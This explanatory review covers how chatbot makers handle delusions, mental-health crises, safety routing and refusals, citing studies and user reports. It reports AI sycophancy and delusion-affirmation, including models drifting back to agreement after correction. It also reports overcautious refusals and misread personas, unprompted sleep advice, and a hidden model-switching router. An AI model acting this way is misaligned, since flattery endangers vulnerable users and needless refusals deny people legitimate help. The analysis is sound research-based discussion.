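| User in the 2025 Model Spec | Desired reply | Undesired reply |
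|---|---|---|
| Believes newscasters read his thoughts, seems calm | Mentions coincidence and asks about times when the broadcast didn't match | Calls the match uncanny and asks when it happens most |
| Has the same belief, is stressed, asks why they target him | Sympathises, gives no reasons, suggests human help and a crisis line | Invents hidden microphones, cameras and satellites |
| Feels incredible after two nights without sleep, wants to fly tomorrow | Recommends rest and talking to someone | Praises the energy and lists cheap flights |

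There are good reasons to explore a belief with the user rather than flatly contradict it. People who are contradicted may defend the belief harder, or leave and find a chatbot that agrees. In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, therapists usually examine the evidence for a belief with the patient before offering another explanation. The question about broadcasts that didn't match similarly prompts the user to look for evidence against his own idea. Exploring also does less damage when the chatbot has misjudged someone, because a person with an odd but true story can answer a question more easily than a denial.

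But a therapist knows the patient, sees their face and has months to work in, while a chatbot has only text and tends to agree, so exploring a belief can easily become encouraging it. The desired reply to the calm viewer opens by calling his experience interesting and says he seems to have noticed "a strong link". Someone already convinced might remember that part and forget the question. OpenAI had recognised this danger in its example of the sleepless user who felt invincible. There, it proposed explaining that lack of sleep is dangerous and recommending rest before anything else.

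OpenAI's dividing line is mostly whether the user is in distress, which is a poor guide to danger. A man who thinks he has overturned modern physics may be delighted and also about to resign from his job. The separate rule for mania will cover some people like him, but not those who sleep well and write calmly.

Small experiments suggest that getting a model to keep to an approach is harder than choosing one. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation*, Luthra (2026) used simulated users to make delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen over several turns. He tried telling the model to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and having it assess itself midway through the conversation. All three interventions produced explicit pushback, but in every case the models drifted back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the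 user returned to the subject.

When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the model criticised them correctly. His best explanation is that the model's earlier agreement outweighs one brief correction. He hasn't tested this, and he ran most of the interventions only on Haiku 5.5, but the explanation fits the finding in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that a chatbot's earlier messages were the largest influence on its later ones. If he is right, a single firm denial or good question late in a long conversation will achieve little.

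### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

A year later OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

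According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and it should not infer such a request from what they seem to want to hear. For ungrounded beliefs, this means the model should not treat a user's excitement about his theory of physics as a request for praise. New guidance also covers how the model should use past conversations and memories to work out what a person intends, which could help it tell a novelist from someone in despair.

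OpenAI now warns that seeking only users' immediate approval fails them when they most need a model's judgment, while privately deciding what they "really" want is "risking paternalism or worse". The model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and give them a chance to reflect, for example before they send an angry email. It should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision.

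This principle is hard to reconcile with the request for a flight to Iceland. Read plainly, it implies that ChatGPT should mention the two sleepless nights and then search for the flight if the user still wants it. If he is manic, there is a sound argument for holding back, because mania impairs the reflection that the principle relies on and makes his insistence weaker evidence of what he wants. But if the user is a student who stayed up for her exams and writes a little grandly, holding back would be the paternalism that OpenAI warns against. A few lines of text may not be enough to tell the two apart.

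Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 examples probably remain a fair guide to what OpenAI wants. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI cut passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity as mere matters of style. Users who already found ChatGPT cold might agree, though care is now one of the five values and OpenAI wants the style to adapt to each user's preferences. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

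### Anthropic and the price of pushback

Anthropic shapes Claude's replies with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation on Claude.ai, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers during training. Anthropic judges what is appropriate using feedback from people and data that it generates from its view of Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts.

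For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic has also put part of the safeguard outside Claude's replies. When a classifier finds signs of risk in a chat, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. The classifier is designed to flag fiction about suicide too, so a novelist writing such a scene may well see the banner. Claude can still write the scene, so this false positive hinders the novelist much less than a reply containing only a helpline number would.

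Anthropic's account describes no such banner for delusions, so the safeguard has to come from the chatbot's reply. Anthropic tested its late-2025 models by having one Claude model play out worrying scenarios over dozens of exchanges while another graded the transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

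The three Claude 4.5 models did far worse when they took over a conversation that might already have gone wrong. Anthropic had them continue real chats between users and older Claude models as if the earlier replies were their own. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of the chats, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic hadn't selected the chats for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, but the company accepted that all three models had much to improve.

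Haiku did best because its training had emphasised pushback, which Anthropic found could feel excessive to users. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus, which probably explains Opus's lower score. The company sees a trade-off between warmth and resistance to sycophancy, a rare admission from a developer that the same trait can make a model safer and less pleasant. However, this is only Anthropic's interpretation of three models that differ in more than their pushback.

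Character.AI, whose main product is companionship, has taken the blunter measure of ending open-ended role-play for users under 18. This removed the risk more completely than any retraining could have, but it also took more away from those users.

### The long conversation reminder

In 2025 Anthropic tried to solve the problem of long chats by adding a block of text, called the "long conversation reminder", to the end of the user's message. Its software did this once a conversation passed a certain length or a classifier flagged something. The user didn't see the reminder in the chat, but UX Magazine reports that it showed up in the reasoning Claude displays.

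The text instructed Claude never to begin a response by calling an idea "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent, or any other positive adjective". It also told Claude to evaluate theories critically instead of automatically agreeing with them, and to avoid reinforcing someone's beliefs if it noticed signs that they might unknowingly be experiencing mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of attachment to reality.

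If a model's earlier replies gradually weaken the effect of its instructions, repeating the instructions at the end of the input is a sensible and simple remedy. But people send many messages in a row because they are absorbed in a novel, a program or a new idea, and Claude may mistake their excitement for mania. Such a user would notice Claude abruptly stop offering praise just as it began to look for symptoms. UX Magazine compares the effect to an order to stop being friendly to a customer and start being suspicious.

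Mary Vale, a co-founder of Codependent AI, uses Claude as a companion with a persona called Simon. She complains that at three o'clock one morning in September 2025, when she was vulnerable, Claude dropped the persona, treated it as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. She argues that taking away a familiar voice at such a moment is harmful in itself, and that a chatbot "is not your psychiatrist".

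The next morning Vale explained the arrangement to Claude, which agreed that it had been wrong, apologised and eventually resumed the persona. She takes this as proof of a false positive. It could equally be the drift that Luthra observed, since a model's apology after a user objects is weak evidence that the user was right. Vale also has a stake, because her organisation promotes such relationships. She is still right that even a justified warning can hurt if it arrives as a sudden change of character in the middle of the night.

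Anthropic seems to have softened the reminder after a petition in late 2025. Codependent AI reports this second-hand, and says that a gentler form still operated in April 2026. It also quotes a leaked system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude must still watch for signs of mania and psychosis and share its concerns openly, but the prompt includes the sentence "Reasonable disagreements between the person and Claude should not be considered detachment from reality." If a reminder isn't relevant, Claude should carry on normally. The wording addresses the complaint, though it leaves Claude to judge which disagreements are reasonable.

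Chatbots sometimes show unwanted concern that doesn't come from a rule the company can edit. In May 2026, Claude was telling users to go to sleep in the middle of a session, and even Anthropic seemed unable to explain fully why, according to Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026).

### Where the rules give no clear answer

Religion has long made it difficult to define delusion. Psychiatrists generally don't count a belief as a delusion if the person's culture or faith shares it, however little evidence there is for it. Members of the same congregation may say "God answers my prayers" and "God has told me to stop taking my tablets", but only the second statement calls for a doctor. A chatbot that refuses to affirm any ungrounded belief would have to argue with both. In practice, chatbots often make the opposite mistake and affirm too much. Willison quotes Anthropic's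 finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The figure for spirituality depends on what the graders counted as sycophancy, since politeness about someone's faith can look much like flattery.

In fiction and role-play, the model is supposed to say things that aren't true. A player who tells the chatbot that satellites are watching him wants it to play along, and suggesting grounding exercises would spoil the game. But some of the worst reported cases involved role-play that went on for days until the user no longer treated it as play. Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in crisis, and found in August 2026 that newer models handled obvious emergencies much better but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Signs that a player has begun to believe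 the story often appear outside it, as when he asks whether the satellites are real or mentions that he has covered his windows.

Unusual ideas can also be right. Hours of messages about a flaw in a standard theory look much the same to a chatbot whether or not the flaw exists. A model may even classify a true report as a delusion if the event happened after its training. Luthra's results suggest that it would partly help to assess the claim by itself, away from the excitement and earlier agreement in the conversation. The user can do that in a new chat, or a company could have a second model do it. The check is only as good as the model's knowledge of the subject.

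Some users want blunt advice and find the sympathetic opening the most irritating part of a reply. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI ranks its rules by who may override them. A supportive, empathetic tone in mental health conversations is a default that users can explicitly switch off, but neither users nor developers can change the rule against undermining real relationships. A woman who has fallen out with her friends can therefore ask ChatGPT to skip the kind words and tell her whether she behaved badly, but she can't have it agree that she should drop them all and talk to ChatGPT instead.

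## Switching sensitive messages to another model

Retraining the default model does not help people who have chosen a different one. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, many users objected, and within days they could select GPT-4o again. OpenAI had just admitted that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive messages, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whatever model the user had selected.

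The company said it chose reasoning models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to trick. It trains them with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model the text of the guidelines and how to reason about them before answering.

### How the router works

The safety router builds on a general router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the general router chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on signals such as when users switch models manually, which replies they prefer and how often the answers are correct.

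These signals work for maths problems, because someone who gets a poor answer will often try a stronger model. They would be a bad guide to distress, since someone with a delusion may go back to GPT-4o because it agrees with them.

Suppose a woman who has selected GPT-4o asks it for themes for her son's birthday party, and it sends a cheerful list with pirates, dinosaurs and a treasure hunt. Then she writes that it will be the first party without his father, and that some nights she doesn't see the point of anything. The safety router classes this message as sensitive and sends it to GPT-5, which replies in a graver tone, asks whether she is thinking of hurting herself and mentions the 988 crisis line. The menu still shows GPT-4o. When she writes that she's fine, just tired, and that her son would love pirates, GPT-4o answers again with party suggestions such as eye patches.

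In late September 2025, she would have had to ask ChatGPT to learn that two models were involved. In the statement Willison quotes, Nick Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model on request. Few people would think to ask. By October, a small note reading "Used GPT-5" might have appeared under the reply.

Switching message by message keeps the interruption short but also limits the protection. GPT-4o gets the third message because it sounds cheerful, though nothing in the woman's life has changed. Someone who calmly explains his new theory of physics may never trigger a switch. If he does, GPT-5 takes over a conversation full of GPT-4o's praise. Anthropic's late-2025 models mostly continued in the same direction when they took over chats from older models.

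### Is the router still running?

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that sensitive messages from people using a non-reasoning model would now go to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model. It said that GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster, had been retrained and now handled signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. In November, The Decoder reported that users who had chosen GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 were complaining of replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", so some messages were apparently going to a small reasoning model again.

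On 11 December OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that this also ended the rerouting of distressed users on those plans. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests. If so, there was less to gain from a switch. GPT-4o was the model users had most often complained of being switched away from, and OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT two months after the change.

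The more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the general router until 14 September 2026. OpenAI then ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking on those plans too, but wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". So the safety router still exists in late 2026, at least for Plus and Pro. OpenAI didn't specify in the notice which model answers, what triggers the switch or how ChatGPT labels the reply, and the release notes up to the end of October list no further change to the safety router.

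OpenAI's newer safety summaries give context to the model that is already answering, which avoids a sudden change of model. However, users may be just as unaware of the summaries as of a switch.

### What users objected to

Many users were angry that OpenAI had not told them when it began switching their messages. It had announced the router in advance, but not the start date. On 27 September, users found traces of the router in technical data sent with ChatGPT's replies, including the name of an undocumented model, "gpt-5-chat-safety". Turley confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing the system, so people had been taking part in a test without knowing it.

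Turley also described the trigger more broadly than OpenAI had, as "sensitive and emotional topics". heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* notes that it wasn't clear how sensitive a topic had to be. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), by a pseudonymous user called Lex, examines 48 exchanges with a chatbot that Lex had named Nexus. The request "Distil that last reply for me" went to the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concludes that the router polices affection for the chatbot. One pair of messages can't establish that, especially as only the second includes praise and a name and the two came at different points in the conversation, but neither message shows acute distress.

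The label came later and didn't satisfy everyone. In the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (Diana, 2025), one user complained that the mobile app gave no sign of a switch, while the desktop version showed the model only when the pointer hovered over a tiny icon. Another user quoted a help article in which OpenAI called the label "the source of truth" and warned that a chatbot can misstate which model it is. That warning undermines Turley's assurance that users could simply ask the chatbot which model they were using.

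Some people who saw the label were still confused. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on the same forum, describes the label appearing while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The user couldn't tell whether OpenAI had replaced the model or mislabelled the reply.

Users also could not turn the router off. The confused user asked for an option to lock a conversation to GPT-4o, and others later asked OpenAI to let at least paying customers disable the router.

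The lack of a choice also mattered to subscribers because they were paying partly for access to particular models. One subscriber, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, called the menu "basically UI theater". Some suspected that safety was an excuse for saving money, since OpenAI charged developers less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. That is unlikely for messages that went to a full reasoning model, which does more computing per answer. The Decoder reports that sending more questions to such models was costing OpenAI money. The suspicion became harder to dismiss once the fast GPT-5 Instant took over, and outsiders have little means of checking it. William Falcon, who runs the company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's models are a black box and that even GPT-4 may have used a router.

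Changes of tone particularly bothered people who write fiction. Diana asked GPT-4o for scenes about a character struggling with guilt, and found that the text became shorter and emotionally flat within two or three exchanges. On her own scale of narrative quality, the replies fell from 14 out of 14 to 4. She chose the criteria and the examples, and knew which replies were new, so the scores reflect only her opinion. She also didn't establish that the router caused the change. Still, she said she wanted believable characters, not comfort, and a reply written with a possible crisis in mind is likely to serve her badly.

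Finally, many adults felt that OpenAI was treating them like children. Nield compares this to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house. In January 2026 the company began estimating which accounts belong to minors, and wrote in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that this would also enable it to "treat adults like adults". This only partly answers the complaint, because adults can be suicidal or delusional too, so knowing a user's age doesn't remove the reason for the router. OpenAI had also said that it would give people the under-18 version when it was unsure of their age, so some adults would be treated as teenagers.

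### How far Reddit and X represent users

Most of these complaints come from Reddit, X and OpenAI's own forum. The largest outburst came in November 2025, when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on the Reddit forum r/OpenAI. Within hours the post had more than 1,200 comments, mostly critical, and over 1,300 downvotes. People said the router had reacted to grumbling about work and to fictional violence in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Some neurodivergent commenters relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and found its inconsistency hard to cope with, and one accused OpenAI of discrimination.

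Even if each of the 1,200 comments came from a different person, the commenters made up fewer than two in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. The Decoder points out that members of r/OpenAI are mostly keen and technically skilled, while most ChatGPT users never explore the different models. Users who search technical data for hidden model names and post them on X are surely no more typical. The reaction elsewhere was also less one-sided. Many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, according to a report carried by BusinessGhana.

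However, the other users' silence doesn't mean that they approved. Someone who doesn't know that ChatGPT has several models won't recognize a switch between them, though she may notice that its replies suddenly sound generic. The posts are good evidence of the kinds of problems users had, but not of how often they had them.

### Should users be able to opt out?

Defenders of the router can argue that most people never chose the model it switches them away from. According to figures from Altman cited by The Decoder, under 1% of free users used reasoning models before the general router arrived, and 7% did once it was in place. Someone in crisis who has never opened the model menu may be able to reach a more careful model only through automatic switching.

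Some evidence suggests that the substitute is more careful. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the retrained GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the type of problem. But these replies all concerned serious problems, so someone like Diana, whom the router may flag by mistake, could still get a worse reply from the substitute.

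The argument about inattentive users also fails to justify overriding people who chose a model. If few people choose one, an opt-out would leave nearly everyone else protected. A better argument against an opt-out is that vulnerable users would be among the first to use it. A man whose chats with GPT-4o confirm his delusion that he is being watched would see GPT-5's doubts as interference, perhaps even as part of the plot, and switch the router off. Some people who have come to depend on GPT-4o's affection would do the same.

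This is a strong reason to refuse an opt-out for signs of suicidal intent or psychosis, but a much weaker one for emotional topics in general, where the router also switches compliments and messages about slaying dragons. OpenAI could keep switching compulsory for acute danger and let adults turn it off for the rest. It could also delay the opt-out by a day or two, so that nobody could turn switching off in the middle of a crisis. A delay would do little against delusions, which can last for months. Treating acute danger separately would also require the router to distinguish it from ordinary emotion, which it apparently did poorly in autumn 2025.

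### Does a hidden switch damage trust?

Any good reasons for denying users an opt-out don't justify hiding the switch, since a company can keep a safeguard mandatory and still tell users when it operates. Users who discover an undisclosed switch learn that the model named in the menu may not be the one replying, and they can start to doubt replies that had nothing to do with safety. In Diana's thread, users blamed the router for a general decline in GPT-4o's writing, and OpenAI's secrecy made that explanation hard to rule out. A better reply doesn't repair this damage, because the users' complaint is about the company's honesty.

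Disclosing the switch also has a drawback, since it may tell people that software has judged them to be in danger. Lex objects that by citing "acute distress", OpenAI implicitly labels everyone it reroutes as a potential crisis case. A bereaved woman who reads that ChatGPT has moved her message to a safety model might feel ashamed and stop writing. A plain note that names the model and links to an explanation would be less likely to have this effect. The "Used GPT-5" label was close to such a note, but users had trouble finding it.

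No experiment seems to have tested whether telling chatbot users about a model switch or another automated intervention raises or lowers their trust. When OpenAI compared everyday replies with and without safety summaries, it asked which replies users preferred, not how they felt about being told about the summaries.

An experiment would have to vary the model and the disclosure separately to show how each affects trust. People in Cheng's study trusted a sycophantic chatbot more than a non-sycophantic one, so a switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 might reduce trust simply because GPT-5 flatters less, even if OpenAI fully disclosed the switch. We can't tell the two causes apart from the complaints on Reddit, because the people who disliked the secrecy had usually also lost a model they liked. The researchers would also need to let some participants discover a hidden switch later, since secrecy can't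 reduce trust until somebody notices it.

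## Refusals and helpline referrals as users experience them

People can chat for weeks without noticing that another model sometimes answers, but an open refusal or a helpline number is hard to miss, and it often comes just after someone has confided something painful. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues asked users and mental health professionals how such replies affect people. They counted a reply as a refusal if the chatbot failed, openly or not, to engage with a request as the user expected, so their results cover both hard and soft refusals.

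An August 2025 survey included 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support, and 21 professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. Participants read accounts of refusals and rated the psychological effect of each on a seven-point scale from "extremely harmful" to "extremely helpful".

The professionals' average rating was 4.07, almost exactly neutral, and the users' was 3.64, slightly negative. The groups are so small that this gap of 0.43 could easily be due to chance; its standard error is about 0.5 if each person is counted once. The two groups together rated the short-term effect (minutes or hours) at 3.49 and the long-term effect (days or more) at 4.07. On average, they expected a refusal to hurt at first and to do about as much good as harm later.

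Only 13 of the users had ever received a refusal while seeking support, so most were guessing. The researchers had also taken the accounts from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly post complaints and rarely mention a refusal that helped them. We therefore can't use the ratings to judge how a typical refusal affects people. Still, the average rating was near neutral even for a collection of complaints, which is milder than the anger on Reddit would suggest.

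### Five phases of a refusal

The team then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals and divided the experience of a refusal into five phases: expectations, trigger, wording, referral and aftermath. Six volunteers can't show how common any reaction is, but their accounts help explain why the same reply protects some people and hurts others.

Users form expectations of chatbots long before anything goes wrong. One man had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbot characters, and everyone he knew had told him about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. He came to think of it as a friend, and when it declined to discuss something, his reaction was "how dare you?", because he felt that friends should be able to talk about anything. The professionals worried that nobody has settled what a chatbot's role is, which leaves users to imagine one. Both users and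 professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation becomes personal. One professional tells all her patients that she must take steps to keep them safe if she fears they will kill themselves. Another suggested a warning, like a medicine label, that lists signs the chatbot has begun to do harm.

Refusals and referrals often result from a misunderstanding. One user remarked that he could manage a couple of drinks when he was young but that one now made him tired. The chatbot answered that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. This irritated him and made him feel that the chatbot was no longer on his side. He also began to worry about what might happen to the things he had told it. He would have preferred it to check whether it had understood him.

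Therapists ask questions to check how much danger a patient is in. One described asking a suicidal patient about a plan, the means to carry it out and any earlier attempt, and becoming more concerned with each yes. A user who isn't at risk can answer such questions in a few seconds. The questions work less well with people who hide their intentions, as some suicidal people do because they don't want anyone to stop them.

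A disabled woman who talked to ChatGPT about her grief said she preferred hard refusals to soft ones, even though the hard ones made her feel ashamed, as if she had brought up something improper. She said a soft refusal can feel gentler to a newcomer, but over time she learned to recognise the stock sentences inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. She found that this "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you". After a hard refusal, she at least knew that something she had written had triggered a safeguard.

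Her complaint resembles the one about the hidden safety router. She liked how the companion app Replika apologises and says it is still learning how to talk about the topic, which avoids blaming the user. This is slightly dishonest, though, if the company has decided that the chatbot should never discuss the topic.

Many refusals end with a referral. The man whom the chatbot had told to speak to a doctor felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could call one. The woman who preferred hard refusals had a more serious objection to referrals. She avoided the 988 line because it had once checked her location and she feared that a call could send police to someone's home. In the United States, crisis lines may involve the police when they believe a caller is in immediate danger.

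The professionals generally favoured referral anyway. They argued that nobody can predict what a chatbot will tell a person in crisis or how that person will take it, and that a clinician can observe a patient's mood in ways a chatbot can't. One pointed out that a user might take any reply as rejection, so the chatbot may as well give the reply that leads to a trained human. They knew that referral had drawbacks. Another said that a helpline number on its own might make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". She would ask which of two services the user could imagine using, which leaves the user some choice.

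This is a good argument for offering a referral, but it depends on the user reaching the clinician. Someone who can't or won't may have no source of help other than an imperfect chatbot.

The man who had thought of ChatGPT as a friend was angry and sad at first when it told him to seek help, and felt he was losing a friend. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right and wished he had listened sooner. He would presumably have rated the referral very poorly if ChatGPT had asked him at the time. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice.

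Others fared less well. One user accepted that the refusal was only a safety precaution but still felt that nobody could help. Another took her questions to Google's chatbot, Gemini, so the refusal did little more than move her to another company's product. A therapist who has to report a patient's suicidal plans can work to regain the patient's trust in later sessions. The interviewees wanted chatbots to follow up too, for instance by asking whether the user had called anyone.

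### Experiments on refusal wording

Interviews can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the disappointment. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, did so by giving 480 people different answers to the same questions. Each participant rated eight prewritten replies while playing an assigned part. Someone asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be collecting them for a light-hearted book or looking for ones to turn against a group of people. The replies followed five strategies:

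- a direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with a reason
- a redirection, which declines but offers related information
- partial compliance, which gives general information without admitting that anything is missing
- full compliance

Participants liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, so their preferences are a poor guide to what is safe. The motive they were assigned made almost no difference to their ratings. Partial compliance was clearly the next most liked strategy, and it reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a direct refusal.

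Partial compliance, as the researchers define it, is a kind of soft refusal, and it seems to have done best partly because it doesn't look like a refusal. The woman who preferred hard refusals perhaps felt differently because she had months to learn what the stock sentences meant, whereas each participant saw each refusal strategy only once, in a single exchange. People may like a disguised refusal only until they recognise it. Redirection, which does admit the refusal, did worse than partial compliance, so users may at first dislike being told openly that the chatbot is refusing.

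The experiment's questions concerned offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy, and no participant was seeking help in a crisis. The results support giving people something useful when the chatbot can't give them everything they ask for, as safe completion aims to do. They are weak evidence for hiding the chatbot's limits from someone who depends on it, because that person is likely to notice them eventually.

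People prefer partial compliance to other kinds of refusal, but Zheng's team found that nine language models seldom used it. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 16 models worded their refusals of 200 harmful requests. In early 2024, models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of refusals. By early 2026, the rate was between 0% and 4%. Refusals were most caring in tone when the request was about suicide or self-harm, yet around 40% of those refusals still described the request as wrong or harmful. A person who is already ashamed may take that as a judgment on them, and under British clinical guidance, staff should avoid being judgmental.

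Li and colleagues analysed only the models' words, so whether users feel judged is still a guess. On users' reactions, they cite an earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024), in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. Zheng's result agrees with this. Neither experiment shows whether a kinder refusal makes a suicidal person safer.

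### Abrupt refusal secondary harm

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm a chatbot causes by suddenly ending an emotional conversation for safety reasons, especially without a transition. They call it secondary because it comes from the safeguard, not from the user's original trouble.

One argument against abrupt refusals is that they may leave users feeling abandoned and less willing to ask anyone for help again. People who confide in a chatbot can come to feel safe with it, even if they know it is a machine. According to attachment theory, which began as an account of the bond between infants and carers, suddenly losing a source of comfort is especially painful for people with a history of rejection or trauma. Therapists' ethical rules likewise treat ending therapy without a transition as abandonment.

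A proposed "compassionate completion standard" would replace sudden refusals with a sequence of steps. The chatbot explains its limits early. When a dangerous subject comes up, it slows the conversation down, acknowledges the user's feelings and says plainly that its rules restrict what it can discuss. It also tells the user, "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." It offers two to four options, such as a grounding exercise, a message to someone the user trusts or a plan for calling a helpline. It then agrees on a next step with the user and checks that the plan is workable.

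Ni and Yang rely almost entirely on argument. Their evidence specific to chatbots consists mainly of a translated post by one distressed user of the Chinese platform RedNote and users' descriptions taken from other publications. They don't estimate how often the harm occurs, and they acknowledge that their remedy is an untested design hypothesis.

Several users in Tang's interviews described shame, anger or loss, which makes the short-term part of the hypothesis more plausible. There is much less support for lasting harm, since the survey's average long-term rating was neutral and the man who had felt he was losing a friend ended up grateful. The comparison with therapy is also imperfect, as Ni and Yang accept, because a chatbot and its user have no agreed goals and the chatbot has no professional duties.

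The proposed standard could itself cause harm. Someone in immediate danger might have to get through several sympathetic messages before reaching a phone number. Its last step invites the user to come back and continue, which may be unwise for someone who already relies on the chatbot too much. Tang and colleagues suggest that refusals hurt partly because companies first made the chatbot so warm. If so, a company could reduce the harm by encouraging less intimacy from the start, though this would help future users more than those who are already attached.

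### Whether people follow a referral

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, recruited in May and June 2025 through the advocacy organisation Mental Health America. "Crisis" covered any distress that overwhelmed a person's usual ways of coping. The most common triggers were conflicts or losses involving other people. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts when they turned to the chatbot.

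Forty-two of the 53 people (79%) were satisfied with the conversation. About a third had turned to a chatbot because they feared people would judge them, a similar share because they couldn't reach a professional or a friend at that moment, and a quarter because they didn't want to burden anyone. More than half had never tried a helpline.

After the conversation, 60% took what the researchers count as a positive action: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. Another 16% went to sleep, which may mean they had calmed down. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent got frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to bed.

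These results are somewhat biased in chatbots' favor. The researchers asked people about their most memorable conversation, and those whom a chatbot had harmed most may have been unable or unwilling to answer. There was also no comparison group, so some respondents might have called their therapist even without talking to a chatbot. But more than a third went on to contact someone, which contradicts the idea that people who confide in a chatbot have given up on other people.

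Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a good response should make the user readier to take a positive action and calm any intention to do something harmful. They draw on the stages of change model, a theory of how people alter their behaviour. In the contemplation stage a person knows that something is wrong but isn't ready to act, in the preparation stage they build up the ability to act, and in the action stage they act. The researchers place people who open a chatbot in a crisis in the contemplation stage, so referring them to a helpline requires them to skip preparation and go straight to action.

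A chatbot can instead help the user prepare, and might ask who could be supportive before helping her decide what to say to that person. By this test, a reply can succeed if the user texts her brother and never calls a helpline, but giving the correct number doesn't guarantee success. The test is hard to apply because a company can see what a user types but not whether she later speaks to her brother. The researchers warn that this gradual approach may be unsuitable when someone needs help immediately.

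Evidence from search engines is mixed. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) analysed ten months of suicide-related searches on Bing and Google in four places, including the United States and Britain. They found no link between seeing a helpline notice and searching about suicide again. Their data did not include calls, so some people may have called a helpline and still searched later.

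Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) had more encouraging results in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*. They placed advertisements on the results pages of suicide-related searches, and many people called a national hotline from the page the advertisements linked to. Google was probably already showing a hotline banner above the advertisements, so people who ignore one referral may respond to another, and how a company presents a referral could matter a good deal.

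Referrals by humans often fail too. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026) describes a study of 376 callers to the American suicide prevention line. Of the suicidal and crisis callers whom the line referred to mental health care, 44% used it. The obstacles included callers' own attitudes, money and the way care is organised. These people had already called for help, so they were probably more willing to accept it than someone typing to a chatbot.

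Cost also comes up in later research on chatbot users. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support. One man had stopped going to therapy, partly because of the cost, and had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT. It later began telling him that they couldn't talk about certain things. Another participant couldn't afford online therapy even at a reduced rate. Advice to see a therapist would be of little use to either of them unless it included an option they could afford.

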